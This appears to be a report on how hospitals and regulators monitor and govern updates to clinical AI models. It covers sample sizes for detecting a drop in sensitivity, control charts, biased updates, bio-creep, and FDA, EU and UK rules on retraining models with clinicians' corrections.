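Suppose a model is known to catch 90% of cases, and an update lowers this to 80%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of confirmed cases it needs is about

(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

The first term allows for chance variation if nothing has changed, and the second allows for it after a real fall. A hospital with five confirmed cases a month would need about 17 months, while fifty such hospitals pooling their results would need under two weeks.

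This is an argument for pooled monitoring rather than pooled updates. Over 86 cases, the worse model misses about nine more patients than the old one. If fifty hospitals install the same bad update and share their results, they can detect the problem after about nine extra misses in total. If they don't share results, each has to find the problem alone, and the total is about 430. Fifty hospitals that each made an equally bad update of their own would also miss about 430 extra patients.

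Combined results can hide a local failure, though. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% at one of the fifty hospitals and stays the same at the others, the combined figure falls only to 89.4%. Detecting a change that small would take about 20,000 cases, or more than six years. The affected hospital could detect its own fall with about a dozen cases, in two or three months. A vendor should therefore look at each hospital's results as well as the total. With a 5% false-alarm risk at each hospital, however, two or three of the fifty would look abnormal by chance at every check.

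The figure of 86 is also optimistic because it assumes that the hospital already knows the old model's sensitivity. If the hospital had to estimate this from its own patients, it would need about 200 cases before the update and 200 after, which would take more than six years at five a month. Running both versions on the same stored cases would be much quicker. If the old version alone catches 12% of the cases and the new version alone catches 2%, about 108 cases are enough to detect the difference. The hospital may already have these in its archive, so it could do the test before any patient depends on the new version.

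All these calculations require a count of every true case, including the ones the model missed. A hospital that investigates only the patients its model flags will find very few of those missed cases.

### Monitoring when outcomes are late or doubtful

Hospitals already have methods for noticing gradual declines in care. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend that a dedicated hospital unit apply them to AI. The main tool is the control chart, which plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure leaves its normal range.

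One type, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, is good at finding small, lasting changes. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the hospital would keep a running score, adding ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.69, for each case the model missed and subtracting ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.12, for each case it caught. The score never goes below zero. While sensitivity stays at 90%, the score tends to fall back towards zero. At 80%, it rises by about 0.04 per case on average until it crosses a limit. Setting that limit lower detects the problem sooner but causes more false alarms.

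A model's accuracy can fall because the hospital is seeing different patients or because the same signs now predict a different outcome, and an alarm doesn't show which happened. Feng and colleagues describe separate charts for the two causes, since only the second means that something the model learned is no longer true.

Outcomes may also arrive too late to be useful. PERISCOPE's 30-day prediction takes at least 30 days to check, and treatment may have changed the outcome by then. Hospitals can instead use surrogate labels, which are easily recorded stand-ins for the outcome, such as more than 72 hours of antibiotics for an infection. But surrogates can change when the outcome doesn't. If a hospital shortened its standard course from five days to three, some infected patients would no longer pass 72 hours. The hospital would count fewer infections, and a good model would appear to overestimate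 the risk. A hospital that relies on a surrogate should have someone review a random sample of charts, especially after a policy change.

Monitoring a model's inputs doesn't require data on patients' outcomes. The Toronto team compared each fortnight's patients with earlier ones. Their method detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, so it doesn't respond to every change in equipment.

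This kind of monitoring is poorly suited to finding a bad update, because an update changes the model without changing the patients. Hospitals could also track the share of patients the model flags. If that jumped from 10% to 15% the day after an update, staff would know to investigate without waiting for outcomes. But they would miss an update that flagged as many patients as before but chose the wrong ones.

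There is little evidence on how well any of this works in daily use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and related safeguards for AI in many industries, few of which had tested their methods in realistic working conditions or over long periods.

### How an update with a better average can miss more patients

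*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) simulates an update that passes most of the usual tests but fails one group badly. The study used records of 78,475 emergency department visits. Three hours after each patient arrived, a model estimated the chance of admission to hospital, and the 20% of visits with the highest estimates went on an alert list. The original model used information such as age and vital signs. The update added laboratory results, which about one patient in six didn't have yet.

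To separate the effect of the new data from that of retraining, the team also retrained the model on its old inputs:

| | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with lab results | Updated, with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients without lab results who were on the list | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| All admitted patients who were on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Alerts that were right | 80.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |

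The update raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.802 and caught more admitted patients overall. But admitted patients without lab results almost disappeared from the list, mainly because the model had learned that untested patients are usually less ill. This is true on average, so the update improved their risk estimates. The model retrained on the old inputs estimated their average risk at 33.9%, the updated model estimated it at 26.7%, and the true rate was 22.7%. A team that checked AUC, calibration and the share of correct alerts would have seen improvements in all three.

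The results were nearly the same at a second hospital, where the share of these patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. A simple fix reversed almost all of the loss with little downside. The team kept the new scores but set separate thresholds for patients with and without lab results, so that the untested group got the same share of alerts as under the retrained model. At the first hospital, however, the list still caught fewer untested Black patients who were later admitted (11.7%, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining).

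Admission is a poor outcome to use for this test because clinicians often order blood tests for patients they already expect to admit, so the updated model may have learned their intentions. However, the problem also appeared when the model predicted intensive care or death. After the update, the top 5% of patients by predicted risk included 22.7% of critically ill patients without lab results, compared with 30.7% after retraining. These were simulations on past records, so nobody knows whether the missing alerts would have harmed patients.

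### When clinicians' experience goes out of date

Clinicians who use a model for a year learn when to trust it. They may notice, for example, that it exaggerates risk for older patients, and start to discount those scores. An update can make that experience misleading. In Siddappa's simulation, the weight the model gave to age fell by about a quarter when lab results were added. A doctor who kept discounting older patients' scores might then dismiss correct warnings.

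Researchers measure this kind of disruption using pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who didn't. A model orders a pair correctly if it gives the patient who had the outcome the higher score, and its AUC is the share of pairs it orders correctly. Compatibility is the share of the old model's correctly ordered pairs that the new model also orders correctly.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, the old model orders 800 correctly and two candidate updates each order 850 correctly, so both updates have an AUC of 0.85. The first update keeps all 800 and fixes 50 of the old mistakes. The second keeps only 750 and fixes 100. Its compatibility is 750 ÷ 800, or about 94%, and clinicians would see 50 new errors in pairs that the old model got right. The first update would be easier for clinicians to work with, at least in the early months.

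In Siddappa's experiments, training a model to be more compatible reduced the number of new mistakes, but the model also corrected fewer old ones. The training didn't solve the problem with the alert list either. One version left the order of the untested patients unchanged, yet the list included only 7.3% of the untested patients who were later admitted, because tested patients had moved ahead of them.

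Retraining a model can change its predictions even when the data stay the same. In *Instability in clinical risk prediction models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained the same models repeatedly on the same data and found that results for individual patients could differ significantly. This happens because training involves some randomness, and many different sets of parameters fit the data about equally well.

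Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied a series of updates to a predictive model. It predicted in which weeks 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes would have repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. From one version to the next, between 0% and 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk. About 5.4% of patients from lower-income households had unstable predictions, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The AUC didn't always reveal such differences.

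Keeping the old model was a poor alternative because its average AUC was about 0.60, compared with about 0.65 after retraining on all past data. Retraining on only the latest batch of patients brought almost no improvement. Bilionis and colleagues say it also consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their averages are mixed. The share of high-risk weeks that the model caught differed between older and younger children by 17 percentage points with the latest batch and 12 with all past data. Between boys and girls, the gap was 13 points with the latest batch and 16 with all past data.

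Retraining can also improve a model's overall performance without removing disparities for high-risk groups. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* found this in a model of long-term opioid use, which systematically underestimated risk.

Before switching, a hospital could run both versions on recent patients and identify those who would have moved on or off the alert list. Clinicians could review a sample of these patients, and the hospital could break down those changes by age, income and whether the patient had been tested. This comparison would have exposed the failure in Siddappa's simulation. It would also give clinicians some warning of which habits they need to change.

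### How approved updates can add up to a decline

A model can get worse in small steps even if somebody tests every update. Regulators know this problem from drug trials, where it is called bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, the tenth can be much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for AI. In their main tests, an update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and didn't lower the other by more than five percentage points. This rule allows for the fact that a model often has to give up a little of one to gain some of the other, but a series of acceptable updates can still lower both. If one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse,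 each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

The team compared several rules for approving updates. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing slightly worse models of this kind. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the model's sensitivity at the end:

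| The update has to be acceptable compared with | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| (No updates allowed) | 0.788 | 0.697 |

Testing only against the previous version let sensitivity fall gradually by about seven points. Testing only against the original version prevented that, but in the second simulation it let the manufacturer lose improvements it had already made. Testing against every approved version worked well in both simulations.

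That third rule also limited the total risk of approving a bad update. If a manufacturer submits 20 unacceptable updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The rule made individual tests stricter to keep the expected number of bad approvals low, so good updates took longer to pass. When the proposed models were improving quickly, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753 under this rule and 0.771 when updates had to be acceptable only against the last version.

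The guarantee depends on the patients staying much the same. In another simulation, the relative performance of the models kept changing over time, so bad updates sometimes looked good. The strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model without updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for rules that still control errors when patients change. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

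Any of these rules needs many confirmed cases. A hospital would need about 280 to show that an update's sensitivity is no more than five percentage points below a known 90%, assuming the update is in fact just as good and the hospital accepts a 5% risk of passing a bad one. At five cases a month, that would take one hospital more than four and a half years, while fifty such hospitals together could do it in about five weeks. So a small hospital that retrains its own model every year can't protect itself against bio-creep using only its own patients. It could also test each version on other hospitals' stored cases, but it would learn little from them about the local differences that led it to retrain.

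## What regulators require when a model changes

Before a retrained model reached any patient, a regulator could require tests like those Feng and colleagues simulated. But device regulators can require them only for software that is legally a medical device, and many of the tools that clinicians correct every day probably aren't.

### When is decision support a device in the United States?

US law defines a device by its purpose. AI counts as one if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains, while the FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. In 2016 Congress also took some decision support out of the definition. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software for health professionals isn't a device if it meets all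 four of these conditions:

- It doesn't process medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

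Fracture detectors and tumour-outlining tools fail the first condition, so they are devices however carefully a radiologist checks them. Risk models are harder to classify. The FDA updated its guidance on decision support in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can review its reasoning. The new version is more relaxed about software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if it meets the other conditions.

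Sepsis alerts are hard to fit into the exemption, because a nurse with a deteriorating patient has little time to review how a neural network reached its score. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. The agency still regulates at least some of these tools, as its clearance of Bayesian Health's product in April 2026 shows. Even so, a hospital may have bought a sepsis model that the FDA never reviewed.

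AI scribes mostly fall outside the definition of a medical device because they document care. Some could still fall within it. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of a tool that is supposed to summarise a consultation but adds a diagnosis that nobody discussed. The maker of an ordinary scribe, though, can generally retrain it on doctors' edits every week, or give every doctor a personal version, without asking the FDA. Device law therefore places the fewest limits on the use of corrections from scribes, the tools that collect the most corrections.

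### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

A manufacturer of software that is a medical device usually needs to make a new FDA submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A vendor that retrained its model separately for 200 hospitals, twice a year, might have to make 400 submissions a year.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this. The manufacturer describes its planned changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the same Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorised plan doesn't need another application. The FDA was accepting such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*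 (2026).

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August of that year. It covers all three main routes to the US market: the 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. Like all FDA guidance, it isn't binding, and manufacturers don't have to have a plan at all. A plan has three parts, which the table applies to an invented sepsis model:

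| Part | What the manufacturer sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it must reach | Retrain on new patients to reduce false alarms, while still catching at least 80% of sepsis cases |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test and release the update | Use adjudicated cases instead of nurses' clicks; test on sealed cases; tell each hospital which version it has |
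| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol reduces the risks | The new version might miss patients who haven't had blood tests yet, so report their results separately |

FDA staff explained in a webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), that a change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't list it, or if the manufacturer doesn't follow the listed methods or meet the performance targets. If the invented model's new version caught only 78% of cases, the vendor couldn't release it under the plan, even if it raised far fewer false alarms. The vendor would then have to determine whether the ordinary rules required a new submission, which they usually would.

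An earlier edition of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives examples of changes that do and don't need a new FDA review. In one, software monitors patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. If a retrained version meets the plan's targets, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals without further FDA review. If the manufacturer discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to sell it for that purpose, the FDA has to review the new claim first because the plan doesn't cover it.

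A plan can cover most of the ways hospitals and vendors are considering using corrections. The manufacturer has to specify whether software will make each change automatically or a person will review it first. It also has to specify whether every copy of the device will receive the same change or copies will differ, for example because of hospital or patient characteristics. So the guidance allows local updates, even automatic ones, if the manufacturer can show in advance how it will keep them safe. Its examples don't include differences between individual clinicians. A manufacturer that wanted a sepsis model to learn each nurse's preferences would have to persuade the FDA that two patients with the same blood results should get different alerts because their nurses have different habits.

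The guidance does not bar manufacturers from training a model on clinicians' corrections, but they must describe how they will collect that data and determine the right answers. This is hard to do convincingly for dismissed alerts.

The rules also offer some protection against bio-creep. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer has to consider the combined effect of the changes and explain why the device will remain as safe and effective as it was without them. If another manufacturer seeks a 510(k) on the grounds that its product is similar, it has to compare that product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Both safeguards rely on comparison with the original device. In Feng's simulations, this kind of comparison prevented a slow decline but not the loss of later improvements. To guard against that loss, a manufacturer could add a comparison with every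 released version to its protocol.

There seems to be no official count of how many authorised AI devices have these plans. The trade association AdvaMed put the total number of authorised AI devices at more than 1,300 in December 2025, but that figure includes devices with and without a plan. Helsedirektoratet reports that, as of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that uses continuous learning. There is no clear public example since then of an authorised device that retrains itself on clinicians' corrections, either at one hospital or everywhere. Manufacturers have used plans mainly to move from one locked version to the next, as Fibresolve's manufacturer did.

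### The FDA's questions about generative AI

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) works best when the manufacturer can predict what will change. That is much harder for a device built on a general-purpose language model. Its behaviour can change when the manufacturer retrains it, when somebody rewrites a prompt or alters the documents it searches, or when the supplier updates the underlying model.

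In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance, and it proposes no change in policy. The FDA leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The law firm Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, because the FDA's first discussion paper on changes to AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

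In the paper, the FDA considers testing these devices somewhat as doctors are tested, first on standard sets of questions and tasks, then with some form of clinical confirmation. One reason, MedTech Dive reports, is that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured", not just the language model inside it. This could complicate personal updates. If a device adds each doctor's earlier edits to its prompt, 500 doctors have 500 configurations, and the FDA would need to decide how many a manufacturer has to test.

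The FDA's questions about monitoring are more relevant to corrections. The options it describes include repeating the standard tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for drift. It also asks who should do this work, which could involve manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional societies. For changes, Arnold & Porter describe options ranging from a manufacturer only documenting the change in its own quality system to the FDA authorising it beforehand, with PCCPs as one option in between. The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect that a supplier's update has altered its device.

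The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a device consultant at a law firm, is sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also points out that current rules require manufacturers to recheck a device when they change its design, but a generative model's performance may drift without any design change to trigger a recheck.

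More monitoring is worthwhile because some failures appear only in use, but it is a poor substitute for testing if nobody can measure the outcome. Even with good outcome data, a small hospital might need more than a year to notice that a model had become worse. If the FDA accepts more monitoring in exchange for less testing, it should at least ask manufacturers to show how many cases their monitoring would need and how long it would take to collect them.

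The paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One disagreement is about who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That position makes sense when a hospital uses a product as sold, but it is harder to defend when the hospital wants the freedom to retrain the product itself.

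The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, wants the FDA to keep premarket review rigorous and strengthen surveillance, according to Targeted News Service's headline summary. On that view, monitoring should supplement testing before release, not replace any of it.

Business groups worry more about unpredictable rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But it wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device, and then to give objective criteria with worked examples. It fears that small differences in how manufacturers describe their products could lead to very different rules, and that manufacturers would then design around the categories instead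 of reducing risk. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, also calls for oversight based on risk, but groups that support this principle can still disagree widely about the rules.

Many of these positions had appeared in two earlier rounds of discussion. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the agency's pathways needed updating. Later that year, the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in real use. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said monitoring was the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed new requirements. The device makers' association MDMA sensibly distinguished locked models from those that keep learning, which need more frequent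 checks.

The American Hospital Association told the FDA in that round that AI tools are designed to be adaptive and are "continually updating to improve model accuracy", but this is true of very few of the devices the agency has authorised. 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers, reports that the association also asked the FDA to capture problems such as unstable algorithms in its adverse event system. This would be useful because the system misses gradual declines in performance.

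### Europe has two sets of rules

In the European Union, a medical AI product must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, and later the AI Act. Under the Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment almost always needs certification by a notified body. A sepsis model would probably be in one of the higher risk classes because a wrong output could contribute to a death. The AI Act treats an AI device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, so most diagnostic and predictive tools qualify.

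Three articles of the Act are relevant to clinicians' corrections. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding or reversing its output, and stopping it. The article also mentions automation bias as something overseers should be able to stay aware of. A button for rejecting an alert is therefore part of complying with the Act, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to store the rejection or learn from it.

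Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a system that continues to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. The provider must also address any such feedback loops that remain. This wording fits a model that updates itself in use. The danger is much the same when a manufacturer retrains a locked model once a year on records the model has influenced, but the wording doesn't clearly cover that case. Other parts of the Act might, particularly Article 10, which covers the quality of training data and possible biases in it.

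The third is Article 43, which requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the rules, after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception is close to an American PCCP. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment, so planned retraining of a locked model should be exempt too.

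The Medical Device Regulation, however, has no equivalent exception. A manufacturer generally needs its notified body's approval for a significant change to a certified device, even if it planned the change in advance. In principle, an update could avoid a new assessment under the AI Act and still need one under device law. The Act reduces duplication by having the notified body check both sets of requirements in a single procedure, but that doesn't remove the conflict. Notified bodies have also been wary of learning devices.

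In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising medical device law to introduce predetermined change plans. The proposal would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply to them directly. If both changes became law, device law would set nearly all the rules for how a medical model may learn.

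The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. For the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendments also gave companies more scope to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. That could help a developer discover that an update has removed one group of patients from the alert list. The amendments kept the core duties in Articles 14 and 15.

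A transitional rule could discourage updates around the deadline. The Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, so a manufacturer may avoid the new duties by leaving its old model alone. A cautious manufacturer might even avoid retraining with the same inputs and network, because it isn't clear whether that would count as a change of design.

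### The United Kingdom

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), favours predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) but has less law to support them. In October 2023 it published joint principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, a plan should have clear limits and controls that match the risk. The manufacturer should gather evidence throughout the device's life and be open with users about what is changing. Canada has since included PCCPs in its guidance, in much the same form as the FDA's.

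The principles aren't binding. Devices in Great Britain come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate this kind of software and have no counterpart to section 515C. A manufacturer that makes a substantial change to a certified device therefore normally needs to go back to its approved body, the British version of a notified body. The MHRA has said it wants to include change plans in its reformed rules. It named its work on adaptive AI Project Ship of Theseus, after the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after its owners have replaced every plank. Regulators face a similar question about a model that changes a little with each batch of corrections.

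Britain's older classification rules let manufacturers certify much decision-support software themselves, so no outside body approves the first version of that software or its updates. Rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices more actively and report serious incidents within 15 days. But incident reports, like those to the FDA, could easily miss a slow loss of accuracy.

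The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for working through regulatory problems with real products. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so a manufacturer selling across the whole UK has to deal with both the EU and British systems.

### Who may retrain a purchased sepsis model?

Suppose a hospital has bought a certified sepsis model. For two years, its nurses have answered the model's alerts with "no infection suspected" or another response, and experts have reviewed a sample of these answers. The hospital now wants to retrain the model on these corrections and use the new version on its own patients.

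In the United States, the rules depend on whether the model is a medical device and, if it is, largely on who retrains it. If the model isn't a device, the hospital needs permission only from the vendor, not from the FDA. If it is a device, a vendor with an authorised plan that covers retraining for individual hospitals can retrain it without a new submission, as long as the vendor follows the protocol and the new version meets the targets. The vendor remains the manufacturer, and the hospital is a customer that supplied data.

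If the hospital retrains the model itself, it can't rely on the vendor's plan unless the plan allows for that. Under FDA rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer, with many of a manufacturer's duties. Retraining on local corrections is meant to change performance, so the hospital would probably count as one. It might then need its own FDA submission, a quality system and a process for reporting adverse events.

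There is some room for argument. The law exempts licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for use in their own practice, but this probably doesn't cover a hospital running a model on every emergency department patient. The FDA has also retreated from regulating laboratory-developed tests, another kind of product that healthcare providers make for themselves. It rescinded its rule on them 16 months after publishing it, according to a news item alongside Citeline's *A Brave New World*. That decision doesn't cover software, and a hospital's lawyers would be unwise to treat it as permission. Gottlieb's proposed framework would help academic centres with models they develop themselves, but it's unclear whether it would help with models they buy.

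In the European Union, anyone who modifies a device in a way that could affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that retrains a purchased model would normally need a notified body to certify it. The hospital might avoid this through an exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, if regulators accept that retraining counts as making a device.

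The exemption applies only if the hospital has a suitable quality system and documentation, doesn't transfer the model to another legal entity, and justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. The last condition is hard to meet when the hospital has just bought such a product. It would need evidence that the purchased version works poorly on its patients, like the results from Genk, where PERISCOPE's estimates were generally too high until the team retrained it. The case for a new device is weaker if recalibrating the purchased version would solve the problem.

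From August 2028 the hospital would also have to consider the AI Act. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on duties including those in Articles 14 and 15. The in-house exemption might spare the hospital these duties too, because an AI device is high-risk under the relevant rule only if it needs an outside assessment, and an exempt device arguably doesn't. But this argument is untested, and few hospitals would want to be the first to rely on it.

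**In Great Britain**, the hospital has the most freedom. The device regulations mainly govern products placed on the market, and the MHRA has traditionally not applied them to devices that a health institution makes for its own patients. A hospital trust could probably retrain the model and use it internally without involving an approved body, though it would take on legal responsibility for the result. This exemption wouldn't cover supplying the retrained model to another trust, which is a separate legal entity. The MHRA has been reviewing the exemption, so it may change.

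Smaller adjustments raise fewer legal problems in all three places. If the vendor designed the alert threshold as a setting and tested a range for it, a hospital that changes the threshold within that range is using the device as intended. The same could be true of recalibration if the vendor built it in. But if the hospital intercepts the model's scores and alters them before clinicians see them, it is changing the vendor's device.

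Legally, the simplest way to retrain is therefore for the vendor to do it with the hospital's reviewed corrections, under a plan that the regulator or notified body has accepted, where the law allows such plans. But the vendor has to be willing, and it may be reluctant because local retraining means more versions to test and support, and it remains liable for all of them. A hospital that wants its corrections to change the model should probably negotiate this before signing the purchase contract, while the vendor still has a reason to agree.

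## What hospitals and professional bodies require

Before signing that contract, the hospital should also decide how it will test the tool and who will deal with its mistakes. When a tool falls outside medical device law, as many AI scribes do, patients depend mainly on the hospital for protection. Several organisations have published standards for hospitals. Most cover finding and reporting errors in some detail but don't address whether a model should learn from clinicians' corrections.

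### A voluntary certificate in the United States

The broadest American guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). It covers clinical, documentation and administrative tools, whether or not the FDA regulates them. The guidance isn't binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

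The Joint Commission and CHAI mention that some algorithms keep learning, but only as a reason to monitor them. They also advise hospitals to define in their contracts what a vendor may do with exported data. They suggest that hospitals consider including model outputs and local performance figures in these terms. They don't list clinicians' corrections, but a hospital could easily add them.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a certificate in responsible AI use. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* explains that the certificate covers organisations, not individual tools, so a certified hospital could still use a poor sepsis model. Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey network, was the first to earn it, according to its own *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

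Joel Klein, the network's chief digital officer, describes the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked one tool from the network's inventory and asked to see everything about it, including the vendor's contract and the data the network had used to evaluate it. The assessor then asked staff whether and how they used the tool. One emergency nurse said they treated its output as another data point, like a white blood cell count. Interviews like these can show whether anyone pays attention to a tool, but not how often staff miss its errors, because staff don't know about the ones they missed.

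### England's safety standards

England has older and firmer rules. The DCB0129 standard applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and clinics that use it. Both cover scribes and alerts, even if these aren't medical devices. The company and the hospital each need a clinical safety officer, a log of the ways the software could harm patients, and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable.

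DCB0160 covers modified systems as well as new ones, according to NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards*. A hospital should therefore reassess the risks when a supplier releases a retrained model. A hospital could manage this for two releases a year, but it would be close to impossible for an AI scribe that changed after every edit.

NHS England has described the standards' legal force inconsistently. One of its pages calls compliance mandatory, and its *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls it "legally required". But its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. That usually means a hospital may depart from a standard for a good reason. A stricter duty to comply came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 it can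 extend to IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards.

From June to September 2026, NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* invited comments on revising the standards. Focus groups had complained that the standards didn't deal adequately with AI and that compliance varied. The consultation's 41 questions included whether the guidance should extend to AI and whether the standards should accommodate modern software development, but none was about learning from users' corrections.

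### What English hospitals must do with AI scribes

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is stricter about scribes than US regulators are. It says that a product that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is probably a medical device, while one that only transcribes speech probably isn't. Suppliers on the national register need at least Class I registration, the lowest class, for which manufacturers generally certify themselves.

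NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers. NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete, and leaves the decision about whether a product is safe to the local NHS organisation. The table compares the scribe guidance with the broader standards:

| | Joint Commission and CHAI | DCB0129 and DCB0160 | NHS England on scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
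| Binding? | No | NHS bodies must have regard to them | No, though it refers to laws that are |
| Clinician review | Train users in the tool's limits | No general rule, but a hospital can use review to control a risk | Users must approve outputs before anyone acts on them |
| Errors | Treat them as safety events, tell the vendor and share anonymised details with an independent body | Log hazards and manage incidents | Report them locally, and to the MHRA if the scribe is a device |
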